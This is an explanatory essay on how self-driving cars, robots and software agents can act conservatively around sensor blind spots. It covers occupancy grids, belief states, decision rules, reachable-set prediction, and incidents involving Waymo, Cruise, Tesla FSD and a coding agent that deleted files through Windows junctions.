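# Acting conservatively around known blind spots in an AI system's perception

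## Blind spots, hidden state and what it means to act conservatively

A blind spot is a part of the world's state that matters to a system's task but that its sensors or tools do not report. Examples include the area behind a parked van for a self-driving car, or a change that a software agent's command makes but its output does not show. A blind spot is *known* if the system, or its designers on its behalf, can identify it when the system acts. Acting conservatively around a known blind spot means allowing for what may be in it, for instance by slowing down, waiting, checking first or choosing a step that can be undone. But nearly every useful action involves some blind spot, so a system that stopped for all of them would get almost nothing done.

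*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses the driving simulator CARLA to model a car passing a parked truck. Pedestrians step out from behind the truck at random times and cross at 1 metre per second. The car has an emergency brake for when a crossing pedestrian comes into view, but by then the car may be too close and too fast for the brake to help. In runs that began 120 metres away at 6 metres per second, a controller that only tracked a set speed got past safely in 74 percent of 50 trials.

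On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. According to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026), the company said that its technology detected the child as soon as the child emerged. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into that question. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three earlier collisions between Waymo cars and road users hidden by a larger vehicle, including a cyclist behind a delivery truck. The crash reports assign no blame, and the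 human drivers involved did not avoid the collisions either.

The software counterpart is an agent deleting a folder. In September 2026 a developer described using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a program for analysing old stock-options data. One task was to rebuild a testing environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the environment contained junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted files there. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* puts the loss at 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only source for the story is the developer's Reddit post, since deleted, but the mechanism is ordinary, because nothing in the agent's view of the folder showed that the files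 belonged to anything else.

### Seen to be empty, seen to be occupied, not seen

A car's sensors may have found a patch of road empty, found something on it, or not covered it at all. Robot mapping software usually distinguishes these three cases. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (2025), for example, divides a robot's workspace into free, occupied and unknown space, and the robot goes to the edge between free and unknown space to learn more. Wang and colleagues compute their car's hidden region by subtracting the visible area and the area occupied by objects from the map.

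A planner that works only from a list of detected objects treats unseen areas as empty, without anybody having decided that it should, because the list doesn't record which areas the sensors couldn't see. A stretch of road that the sensors have checked and found clear adds no entries to the list, and neither does a stretch hidden behind a truck, so the planner drives through both at the same speed.

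*OcclusionCBF* (2026) compares two controllers for wheeled robots in a scene modelled on a real accident, in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. Both controllers use a safety filter, which is software that overrides commands that would lead to a collision. The first filter works as designed but considers only detected obstacles, so it lets the robot continue along its planned path while the other vehicle is hidden, then reacts too late to prevent a collision. The second filter also accounts for what the hidden region may contain. It steers the robot away before the robot has detected anything, and the robot reaches its goal.

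With software agents the confusion usually takes the form of a command that finishes without an error message. No error means that the program ran to the end; it is not a report on which files changed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 68 percent of those where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. (These are reports that somebody thought worth posting, so the figure describes incidents that came to light, not agents' work in general.)

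An observation that a space is empty also goes out of date. The mapping paper assumes that unknown space only shrinks as the robot explores, which is reasonable in a building where the walls stay put, but not in traffic. Nyberg and colleagues therefore keep two sets, one for visible road users and one for the possible states of hidden ones. They recompute both at each step because a hidden cyclist can come into view and a visible car can become hidden behind a bus.

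### Known and unknown, lasting and passing

The truck is an easy case because the car can use the truck's position and its own to calculate which region is hidden. The junctions are harder to classify. The agent did not recognise them as links, so it did not know it had a blind spot. But a program can check whether a folder is a junction, and a designer who thought of this could have had the tool check before every deletion. There are many blind spots like this, which the system doesn't know about when it acts but which someone could have identified earlier.

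Other gaps go unnoticed. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian standing in full view. The map then records the spot as seen and empty, so caution about hidden regions doesn't help. Nyberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case by assuming perfect perception within the car's line of sight. The assumption is a sensible way to isolate one problem, but a safety proof that relies on it covers what is hidden behind a truck, not what the camera system fails to detect. Most methods for acting conservatively have a similar limit. They work on known blind spots, so their value depends on how much of the danger lies there.

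Blind spots also differ in how long they last. An occlusion, a region hidden behind something, ends when the car or the obstacle moves, and glare ends when the sun moves. Apple's 2023 report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Nyberg and colleagues, lists 11 occasions when something obstructed a test vehicle's field of view (the region its sensors can observe at a given moment) and the safety driver had to take over. Other blind spots last because a robot has no sensor on one side, or because a tool returns a line of text without listing the files it touched. Waiting can resolve a temporary blind spot, but for a lasting one the choices are to fit a sensor, get the information some other way, or act without it.

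### Hidden state and belief

*Partial observability* is the general name for having to act without seeing the whole relevant state. Chess is close to fully observable, since everything that matters is on the board, while a card game with a face-down pile is not. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a framework that Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists eight parts, which for the car and the truck come to the following:

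- the states the world may be in (someone is behind the truck, or no one is);
- the actions (go, or wait);
- the observations the sensors can return (a pedestrian detected, or nothing detected);
- transition probabilities, for how the state changes after each action;
- observation probabilities, for how likely each reading is in each state;
- rewards, or costs, for what happens;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later outcomes count against immediate ones;
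- a starting distribution over the states.

The planner never observes the hidden state directly. It maintains a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, given everything observed so far. It updates the belief by first predicting how the world will have changed and then correcting that prediction with the new reading. *Belief-State Engine* restates the classic result that the belief contains all the information from the past needed to choose optimally, so two different histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action.

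The observation probabilities let a planner distinguish "nothing detected" from "nothing there". Suppose the chance that a pedestrian is about to step out is 0.001, and the detector never raises a false alarm. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred on an open road, a reading of "nothing detected" has probability 0.01 when someone is there and 1 when no one is. By Bayes' rule, that reading cuts the chance of a pedestrian from 0.001 to about 0.00001. Behind the truck, where the sensor can't see, the same reading has probability 1 whether or not someone is there, so the chance stays at 0.001. The reading gives no information about the hidden region, however good the sensor is. A planner that treats it as proof of an empty road sets the probability to zero in both places, which is a tiny error on the open road and a serious one at the truck.

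A belief state doesn't have to include probabilities. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) defines it as the set of possible states. After each action, the planner works out where every state in the set would lead and drops those that the new observation rules out. This is coarser than a probability distribution, but it is all that some decision methods require. It is also much easier to get right, because it doesn't require estimating how often people step out from behind trucks. Full POMDPs can be solved exactly only for small problems, so planners that use them in practice rely on approximations.

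### Three decision rules

Once the agent has a belief about the hazard, it still has to choose an action. Suppose the probability of the hazard is 0.001. Going ahead causes no loss if the hazard is absent and a loss of 10,000 if it is present. Waiting causes a loss of 1 and safely resolves whether the hazard is present.

The **worst-case rule** picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of going is a loss of 10,000 and the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 1, so the agent waits. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the agent would wait even if the chance of the larger loss were one in a billion.

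The **expected-cost rule** multiplies each loss by its probability. The expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 for going and 1 for waiting, so the agent waits under this rule too.

Under the **probability limit**, which engineers usually call a chance constraint, the agent considers only actions whose probability of harm is at most a fixed risk tolerance, ε, and chooses the one with the smallest penalty. With ε at 0.01, going is allowed because its probability of harm is 0.001. Going also has a smaller penalty than waiting as long as nothing goes wrong, so the agent goes.

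If the hazard probability falls to 0.00005, the expected cost of going drops to 0.5. This is less than 1, so the choice under the expected-cost rule switches to going.

| Rule | What it requires | At probability 0.001 | At probability 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The set of possible states, and the loss in each | Wait | Wait |
| Expected cost | Probabilities, and every loss on one common scale | Wait (10 against 1) | Go (0.5 against 1) |
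| Probability limit, ε = 0.01 | Probabilities, and a chosen ε | Go | Go |

The probability limit is the most permissive of the three rules because its ε of 0.01 is a hundred times looser than these costs would justify. The expected-cost rule switches from going to waiting at a probability of 1/10,000, or 0.0001. Setting ε to 0.0001 would make the two rules agree, but the probability limit gives no reason to choose that figure, because it ignores the size of the loss. If the loss were 10 million instead of 10,000, the agent would still go. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that a chance constraint suits yes-or-no events such as a collision but is a poor fit where some harms are much worse than others.

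Somebody has to pick ε, then, and *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework* (2019) notes that earlier work just set this threshold by hand. Whoever picks it also has to say what period it covers. Some of the planners the paper reviews limit the risk over a whole run, and others limit it at each time step. A 1 percent risk at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63 percent chance of at least one harm over the whole run.

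Using expected cost avoids the arbitrary threshold but requires something harder, measuring a child's injury in the same units as a second's delay. Majumdar and Pavone also object to averages, asking whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car's average behaviour is not to crash. They object to the worst-case rule because a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

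All of this assumes that the probability is known, and for a blind spot it often isn't. One compromise is to use the least favourable probability in a plausible range, which Majumdar and Pavone discuss as distributional robustness. If the hazard probability for the truck is known only to lie between 0.00005 and 0.001, the agent uses 0.001, calculates an expected loss of 10, and waits. Better data on how often pedestrians appear might show that it could have gone.

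### How caution comes to cost too much

That last case is a mild form of *over-conservatism*, caution that does more harm than it prevents. In the worked example, at a hazard probability of 0.00005, an agent that always waits loses 20,000 over 20,000 occasions to prevent, on average, a single loss of 10,000. In other settings, over-conservatism can make the whole task fail. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes a robot crossing debris. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path through the rubble, while a robot that only minimises average cost may enter places that end the mission.

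Wang and colleagues measured how much driving time conservative braking adds. Their worst-case controller brakes whenever the estimated risk is above zero, and equally hard however large the risk is. Starting 180 metres away at 2 metres per second, it took 55.49 seconds to get past the truck, while their own method, which holds the risk within a tolerance of 0.1, took 26.94 seconds. The slower controller was safe in all 50 trials and the faster one in 49, a difference far too small to show that the extra 28 seconds made the car safer. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, since a worst-case controller with a better sense of when to brake would presumably have lost less time. The controller that just tracked a set speed also got through all 50 trials from that start, in 32.68 seconds, but it failed in about a quarter of them from the closer, faster start, so a clean record over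 50 trials can depend on where the car starts.

The expected-cost rule, like the worst-case rule, can make an agent too cautious. The example assumed that waiting would resolve the uncertainty, but the truck is parked, so the view will be just as bad a second from now. An agent that compares 10 with 1 afresh every second will choose to wait every time. After ten seconds, the total cost of waiting equals the expected cost of the risk, and the agent's belief hasn't changed. The rule fails here only because it counts the wait one step at a time. A planner that looks further ahead would count the whole delay and consider whether another action, such as edging forward for a better view, could change the belief.

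## Finding out what the system cannot see

A planner can allow for the space behind a parked truck only if its map marks that space as hidden. Robots and self-driving cars identify hidden space mostly through geometry. Light and laser pulses travel in straight lines, so the software can use each sensor's position and direction to calculate where the view stops.

### Casting rays through a map

A common kind of map is the *occupancy grid*, which divides the surroundings into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across. Every cell starts as unknown. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, supplies the data to fill them in, and the software goes through the pulses one by one:

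1. It draws a line, or ray, from the sensor in the direction of the pulse.
2. It labels the cells that the ray crosses before the point of reflection as free, since the pulse got through them.
3. It labels the cell at the point of reflection as occupied.
4. It leaves the cells beyond that point as they were, because the pulse never reached them.

After doing this for every pulse from every sensor, the software has a map with shadows that widen with distance. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 10 metres ahead hides a strip 5 metres wide at 20 metres and 7.5 metres wide at 30.

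A single pulse can mislead, for instance by bouncing off a raindrop, so mapping software usually stores a probability in each cell and updates it with each reading. Suppose a cell starts out as likely to be occupied as free, and each pulse that passes through it multiplies the odds that it is free by 4. After three such pulses the odds are 64 to 1, which leaves a 1.5 percent chance that the cell is occupied. A cell at 50 percent may have contradictory readings, or no pulse may have reached it. A program that needs to tell these cases apart must also count the readings.

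Wang and colleagues write the hidden region at time step k, the map minus its occupied and visible parts, as

Hₖ = Oₖᶜ ∩ V(xₖ, Oₖ)ᶜ

where O is the part of the map that objects occupy, V is the part visible to a car in state x, and the raised c means everything on the map outside that part. V depends on O because objects block the view, so the software has to find the objects before it can work out what they hide. With lidar, a neural network often does the first job and ray casting the second.

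An error in the first job carries over into the second. If the network misses the truck, the calculated rays pass straight through it, and the software labels the space behind it visible. The car's map then lacks both the truck and any warning about what may be behind it. Casting rays from the raw lidar reflections avoids this, because real pulses stop at the truck whether or not a network has recognised it.

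The formula covers occluded space, space beyond the sensors' range, and space on a side with no sensor, because all three fall outside V. A separate calculation uses reachable sets to determine what might be in the hidden region and how far it could have moved a second later.

A flat grid can also mark hidden space as free because it ignores height. A lidar on the roof can send pulses over a parked car, and the grid then marks the cells behind the car as free, even though a crouching child there would be below the beam. A three-dimensional grid avoids this mistake but takes more computing. A remedy that needs less computing is to mark a cell free only if a pulse reached the ground there.

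### Leaving a margin at the edge

Ray casting shows where a pulse could travel, but a detector may still fail to recognise a pedestrian there. Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a person at that distance may reflect only one or two pulses from each row. The edges of the shadows are also uncertain, because a one-degree error in the car's estimate of its heading puts everything 50 metres away almost a metre out of place on the map.

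Planners can allow for unreliable detection by shrinking the field of view before they compute the hidden region. If a sensor has a range of 100 metres but detects pedestrians reliably only up to 80, the planner treats the last 20 metres as unseen, and it may do the same with a strip along the edge of each shadow. A pedestrian detected at 90 metres still goes on the map, but the planner no longer takes "nothing detected" at that distance as evidence that the road is empty.

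Erring in this direction is safer because treating visible space as hidden makes a planner drive more slowly than it needs to, whereas the opposite mistake makes it drop a precaution it needed. The planner built by Nyberg and colleagues moves a hidden road user to the visible set once the space that user occupies lies inside the field of view. That is right for the perfect detector they assume, but a real detector may need several frames to confirm a detection, and assuming a smaller field of view gives it that time.

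However, at 10 metres per second, a margin that removes 20 metres of view also removes two seconds of advance notice that the road is clear. One figure doesn't suit all conditions, because a detector that works at 80 metres on a clear day may work at only 30 in fog.

### When the camera still delivers an image

Fog, dust and low sun are harder to handle than a truck blocking the view. A camera facing the sun still produces a complete image, and if the detector finds nothing in it, the output looks the same as it would for an empty road.

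In the earlier pedestrian example, "nothing detected" on an open road cut the chance of a pedestrian from 0.001 to about 0.00001. If glare makes the detector miss nine pedestrians in ten instead of one in a hundred, the same reading should only cut the chance to about 0.0009. A planner that doesn't account for the glare still uses the clear-weather figure and underestimates the danger by a factor of about 90.

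The planner needs *degradation detection*, software that checks whether a sensor still works well enough to rely on. If the only sensor is a camera, the software has to do this largely from the degraded image itself. (Researchers have similarly tested whether language and vision models can detect missing input.) False alarms make the job harder. Suppose visibility is bad in one minute out of 1,000, and the software catches 99 percent of the bad minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of the good ones. It will then raise about ten false alarms for every real one, and drivers will soon learn to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but it also delays warnings and causes the software to miss more cases.

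A US investigation of Tesla concerns a system of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, reports that in mid-2021 Tesla began to change from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and that it sent its cars a degradation detection system as a software update. On November 28, 2023, a car with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the person killed as a pedestrian. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported the crash to the agency on June 27, 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

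NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD on October 17, 2024, with four crashes. By March 18, 2026, the investigation covered nine, in which one person died and one was injured. The conditions included sun glare and airborne dust, which are common on ordinary roads. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

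Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had had it. Even if it had prevented those three, the other six would still have happened. NHTSA also suspects that there were more crashes than it knows of, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly.

On the same day in March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could give it grounds to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. In the opening document, which has the same title as the closing one, NHTSA also doubts the updated version of the degradation detection system and adds six recent incidents to examine. It did not yet know when Tesla had released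 the update or which cars had it.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on July 2, the regulator NHTSA asks Tesla how long its system takes to recognise the problem after fog or glare comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. At motorway speed, a car travels about 30 metres during each second of delay. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Too many false alarms could explain the change, and NHTSA separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and what it gave up in exchange, but Tesla's reasons are not public.

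Much of Tesla's side of the case is missing from the public record. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asks for the same protection for material on eight incidents. The investigation was still open in August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 questions and got until September 23.

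The closest thing to a public defence of the camera-only design is a set of private messages from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to the editor of the electric-car site Electrek. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk granted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. The editor replied that high-resolution radars were already on the market.

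Musk's argument is about average driving performance, and he could be right that a noisy second sensor makes it worse, but a second sensor can also show when the first has stopped working. If the radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera image shows none, that is reason to suspect the camera, even if the car can't determine which sensor is correct. Musk's point about noise still matters here, because a radar that often detects phantom obstacles would make this check much less useful.

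The documents NHTSA wants to know more about include an internal Tesla paper titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that the paper almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of cases that radar catches and cameras miss. That is plausible, but it is still a guess.

If NHTSA has read the logs correctly, the nine crashes show that FSD can fail to flag conditions as ordinary as low sun, and that a driver may have had no idea that the car could no longer see properly. They don't show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unaided driver, since human drivers crash in fog too and NHTSA is still asking Tesla for the mileage needed to calculate a rate. They also can't show how often the degradation detection works, because when a warning comes in time, there is usually no crash to report.

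### The space under the car

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The accident involved a blind spot that could not have been predicted from the weather. Cruise commissioned a technical investigation from the engineering firm Exponent and published the findings in January 2024.

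The Cruise car braked, but it hit the pedestrian, ran over her and stopped. Its software registered the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, so the car set off again with the pedestrian beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It finally stopped because of a fault reading from its wheels, and it still had not detected that anyone was there.

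The space under a car is a lasting blind spot, and the hidden-region formula can easily leave it out. If the map counts the car's own outline as occupied, the space beneath it is always in the occupied region O and never in the hidden region H. But Exponent found that a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, and that the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them.

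Her disappearance was also evidence of where she was. A person tracked directly in front of the bumper can't be gone a moment later, so if the sensors no longer find her anywhere visible, she is somewhere hidden, and the nearest hidden place is under the car. A tracker that deletes people it has lost discards this information. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. Staying put isn't always the safest choice, for example on a fast road, but it is hard to think of a good reason to drive on when someone may be under the car.

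### Writing the limits down

Most of these cases involved no malfunction, such as a snapped wire or a crashed computer. Malfunctions are covered by ISO 26262, the older standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as built, because the design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in ways the maker could have foreseen. Engineers call the standard SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

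Under ISO 21448, engineers look for *triggering conditions*, circumstances such as low sun that turn a weakness of the design into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they can improve the sensor, restrict the use of the system or hand control to a driver. For unknown ones, they can only search, through analysis, simulation and road tests, until they have reason to believe the remaining risk is acceptably small.

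Restrictions on use go into the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. Suppose a vehicle needs 90 metres to stop from its top speed, and tests show that its camera detects a stopped car at 150 metres in clear air but only 40 metres in thick fog. The designer might exclude thick fog from the ODD, allow it only at a lower speed, or add a radar and test again.

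A rule against driving in thick fog helps only if somebody can tell when the fog is thick. Degradation detection lets the car recognize, while driving, that it has left the conditions it was designed for. In a supervised system the driver is the other safeguard, but without an alert, the driver has to notice the problem.

In its July letter, NHTSA comes close to asking Tesla for an inventory of this kind. It asks which conditions may reduce the system's ability to detect the path ahead. It also asks in which conditions the system recognises the problem and keeps driving, in which it recognises the problem and hands over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise at all. NHTSA requests the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which an engineer would need to shrink the field of view correctly. It also quotes Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in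 all conditions" and asks whether it is accurate.

Outsiders can check such limits only if they can read them. In a dispute over *The Washington Post*'s request for Tesla safety records, a federal judge accepted that software versions and crash narratives were confidential. But Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge was not persuaded that releasing the operational design domain (ODD) data would do harm.

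An ODD also has gaps. The Cruise car was on a city street at night, which was part of its normal service. A list of roads, hours and weather would not have covered a pedestrian whom another car had thrown under the Cruise car's wheels.

### Signs that the list is incomplete

Ordinary driving logs can show signs of a blind spot long before a crash. A road user can normally enter the visible region only across its edge, from behind an obstacle or from beyond the sensors' range. If a cyclist first appears in the middle of space that the software had labelled visible and free, either the detector missed the cyclist earlier or the label was wrong. The same is true of a vehicle that vanishes from the middle of the visible region, as the vehicles ahead did in some of the Tesla crashes. Some of these events are not errors, such as when a passenger steps out of a parked car, but an engineer can count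 them and check whether they cluster at sunset or in rain.

Takeovers by human drivers can also reveal blind spots. Apple safety drivers took over in 11 cases because something blocked the sensors, and it would be useful to know whether the car itself had flagged the obstruction each time. If it hadn't, either the obstruction is missing from the list of known blind spots, or it is listed and the car can't recognise it.

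Engineers can roughly estimate how much is missing with the Good–Turing method, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. The method takes the share of observations that belong to a type seen only once. If engineers sort 40 takeovers by cause and 6 of the causes occur exactly once, the chance that the next takeover has a cause not yet on the list is about 6 in 40, or 15 percent. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so engineers need to start again in a new city or after a major software update.

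It also depends on complete and well-labelled records, so Tesla's labelling problem weakens it further. If nobody tags a crash as involving glare, that crash can't add glare to the list. The gaps in the records may not be random. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla's automatic reporting receives no data from crashes violent enough to destroy the car's communications system.

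## Working out what could be hidden

Once a stretch of road is marked as hidden on the map, the planner has to work out what could come out of it, and how soon. It calculates how far any car there could get within stated limits on speed and acceleration, and keeps out of that area. Engineers call this *set-based prediction*. The planner can't predict a hidden car's actual path, because it has no way to detect whether a car is there. The *reachable set* of a road user contains every state (position, speed and heading) it could be in after a given time.

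Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, extended the method to road users that the sensors can't see. Earlier versions in practice needed a known position and speed to start from, and Orzechowski and colleagues replaced these with ranges. Their software goes through five steps:

1. It finds every place where the edge of the field of view crosses a lane.
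2. It discards the crossings that can't matter, such as those on lanes leading away from the car, and those where traffic would have to give way to it.
3. At each remaining crossing it places an imagined vehicle, which may be anywhere along the edge and may have any speed from zero to 110 percent of the speed limit.
4. It calculates the area that this vehicle could occupy during each coming tenth of a second.
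5. It accepts a planned path only if the path, including a final manoeuvre to a safe state, stays clear of all these areas.

The imagined vehicle at the edge also accounts for any vehicle farther back, because that vehicle would have to cross the edge to come out and would reach it later.

Step 4 combines two limits on where a vehicle could be. The first comes from tyre grip. If a vehicle starts at position s₀ with velocity v₀ and can accelerate or brake by at most a in any direction, then after t seconds it will be somewhere in a circle centred at s₀ + v₀t with radius ½at². If a is 10 metres per second squared, the radius is 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two. The second limit is that the vehicle stays in its lane and below its top speed. A law-abiding vehicle satisfies both limits, so the software keeps only the area where the two overlap.

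This makes it easy to add traffic rules one at a time. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) adds right of way, turning circles and safe following distances, and includes hidden cyclists, pedestrians and stationary obstacles. Each rule shrinks the predicted area. If the programmer leaves one out, the vehicle loses time but is no less safe, because the area is larger than necessary. *Occlusion-Aware MPC for Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation with Unseen Dynamic Obstacles* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) computes reachable sets for hidden pedestrians around a robot that has no prior map of its surroundings.

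### A hidden lane

Suppose a self-driving car needs to cross a lane but can see only 30 metres along it from the crossing point. The speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. In *Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller add 10 percent to the limit on such a road to allow for speeding, which gives a top speed of about 15 metres per second. To find the farthest point a hidden car could reach, they multiply this top speed by the elapsed time and measure that distance from the edge of the view.

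A car just out of sight could therefore reach the crossing point in 30 / 15 = 2 seconds. The self-driving car needs 3 seconds to clear it, so it must yield. It could go if it saw 45 metres of empty lane.

Waiting doesn't help, because another car could be just out of sight at any later moment. For the same reason, the near end of the predicted area stays at the edge of the view while the far end moves forward at 15 metres per second. *Don't double it* (2026) describes this kind of worst case as an infinitely long vehicle that comes out at maximum speed. According to the paper, planning for it can cause deadlock in dense traffic, and it can even create danger because other drivers can't predict what such a cautious car will do.

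### Phantom agents

A version of the method that needs less computation uses *phantom agents*, imagined road users that the software places in hidden regions so that the planner allows for them. The simplest phantom has a single position and speed, like an ordinary detected car, so an existing planner can handle it without much change. Koschi and Althoff also call their imagined road users phantoms, but each of theirs has a range of positions and speeds. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes an approach between these two, assuming one relevant phantom vehicle in each connected hidden stretch of lane but allowing phantom pedestrians to be anywhere.

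Simple phantoms can miss dangers that a full reachable set includes. In the lane example, a planner might check its path against a single phantom at 15 metres per second and decide to pass just behind it. A real car at 11 metres per second would arrive 0.7 seconds after the phantom, when the self-driving car might be in the way. Adding slower phantoms reduces the problem, but no finite number of them covers every speed.

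Using phantoms may not save much computing time either. Koschi and Althoff's full prediction, which looked two seconds ahead, took about 10 milliseconds per planning cycle on average on the processor in their test car. A better reason to use phantoms is that a planner can easily give each one a probability.

### Remembering what was empty

Suppose now that one second ago the self-driving car saw the lane empty out to 80 metres, and a van has since pulled up and cut the view to 30 metres. Any car now hidden in the lane was more than 80 metres away a second ago. It has covered at most 15 metres since then, so it is at least 65 metres away and needs at least 4.3 seconds to arrive. The self-driving car needs only 3 seconds, so it can go.

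If the self-driving car hasn't set off within 2.3 seconds of its last long view of the road, a hidden car could be less than 45 metres away, so the self-driving car must yield again. After 3.3 seconds, the earlier view adds nothing to the 30 metres still in view.

The calculation also assumes that no vehicle has entered the lane from a side road. If the map shows a side road 40 metres from the crossing point, a car may have turned out of it since the last long view. A planner that assumes such a car is already at top speed can count on only 2.7 seconds and has to yield. Driveways and parking spaces raise the same problem and are less likely to be on the map.

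Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, in *Foresee the Unseen*, applied this reasoning to whole road areas. The update at each time step, in the notation of Theunisse (2024), in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, a thesis at TU Delft, is essentially

Pₖ₊₁ = R(Pₖ) \ Vₖ₊₁

where P is the set of states that hidden road users could be in, R expands it to everything they could reach by the next step, and the last term removes whatever the sensors can now see. At the start, P contains everything outside the field of view.

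The same calculation lets a car use old information from other sources. In *Share the Unseen* (2024), by Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, roadside sensors send cars their observations of free space. If a message reporting an empty lane out to 80 metres is half a second old, the lane is still guaranteed to be empty out to 72.5 metres.

*Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* (Wang, Burger and Stiller, 2021) tracks the possible speeds of hidden traffic as well as its possible positions. If a car's sensors have covered both ends of a hidden stretch of lane for a few seconds and nothing has come out, anything still inside must be slow or stationary. The software divides the possible combinations of position and speed into small boxes, 0.2 metres by 1 metre per second. At each step it expands every box according to the limits on acceleration and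 braking, then deletes any box that overlaps the visible part of the lane. The boxes for high speeds disappear first. In a simulated merge past an obstacle, almost all the boxes were gone after about 3.5 seconds, and the car could proceed.

To check the method, they simulated 1,000 hidden cars with random starting positions, speeds and accelerations in each of three scenes. The boxes always included the cars that were still hidden. This is a good check on the calculation, but it can't show whether real drivers stay within the acceleration limits the software assumed, because the simulated cars all obeyed the same limits. Random acceleration also rarely produces the extreme behaviour that would test the edges of the boxes.

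The method gives no advantage at the corner of a building, where the car can watch only one end of the hidden stretch. The software has to assume that new cars are entering at the other end at any speed. Theunisse also objects that Wang, Burger and Stiller track only the centreline of each lane. A motorcycle at the side of the lane could be hidden when the centreline is in view, and the software would wrongly rule it out. *Foresee the Unseen* avoids this by tracking the full width of the road, but it loses the information about speed.

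*From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) combines this kind of memory with phantom agents, so that the software uses earlier observations when it predicts hazards from hidden areas.

### When an assumption fails

Koschi and Althoff promise what they call legal safety, which means the car will not cause a collision as long as other road users follow the stated rules. Another driver can still hit the car from behind. The promise also depends on the sensor data and map being correct.

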